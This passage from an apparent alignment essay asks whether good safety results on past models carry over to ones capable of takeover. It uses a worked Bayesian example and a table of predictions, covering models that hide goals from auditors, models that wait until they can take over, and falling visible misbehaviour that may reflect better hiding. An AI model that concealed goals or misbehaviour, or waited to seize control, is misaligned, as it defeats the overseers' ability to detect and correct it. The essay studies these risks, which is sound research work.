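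Taken literally, the reply applies to every induction, including the one about bread. A more limited version is correct. Suppose that three hypotheses about a safety method are equally likely at the start. The first is that it works at every level of capability, the second is that it gets worse with each generation, and the third is that it works until a model is able to take over and then fails. Let the chance of a good result on each past model be 95% under the first and third hypotheses and 60% under the second.

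After five good results, the second hypothesis falls from 33% to about 5%, and the first and third each rise to 48%. Good results therefore count in favour of the method, but no number of them can raise the first hypothesis above 50%, because they are equally likely under the third. Distinguishing the first from the third would require a different kind of evidence, such as Carlsmith's experiments with situations left out of training, or a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal activity.

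### Predictions to write down beforehand

The two sides should expect different results from some observations that people could make before any model is able to take over:

| Observation | If lessons carry over | If the objection is right |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers apply methods developed only on an old model to a much stronger one | The methods still prevent most serious misbehaviour | The methods fail until researchers add new fixes |
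| Auditors examine ever more capable models that colleagues have trained to hide a goal | They keep finding the goal about as often | They find it less often in each generation |
| New kinds of misbehaviour appear | They come one at a time and start out mild | Several come together after a capability jump |
| Models meet temptations of a kind left out of training | They resist about as well as they do familiar ones | They resist less as the prize grows |

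Bad results would be strong evidence for the objection. Good results would mostly be evidence against a gradual decline and a sudden break, and weaker evidence against a model that waits. The second row comes closest to testing for such a model, if the goals are hidden as well as a capable model could hide them.

Developers most often report a steady fall in visible misbehaviour, but this would not help settle the dispute, because it should happen whether models are becoming better aligned or better at hiding misbehaviour.
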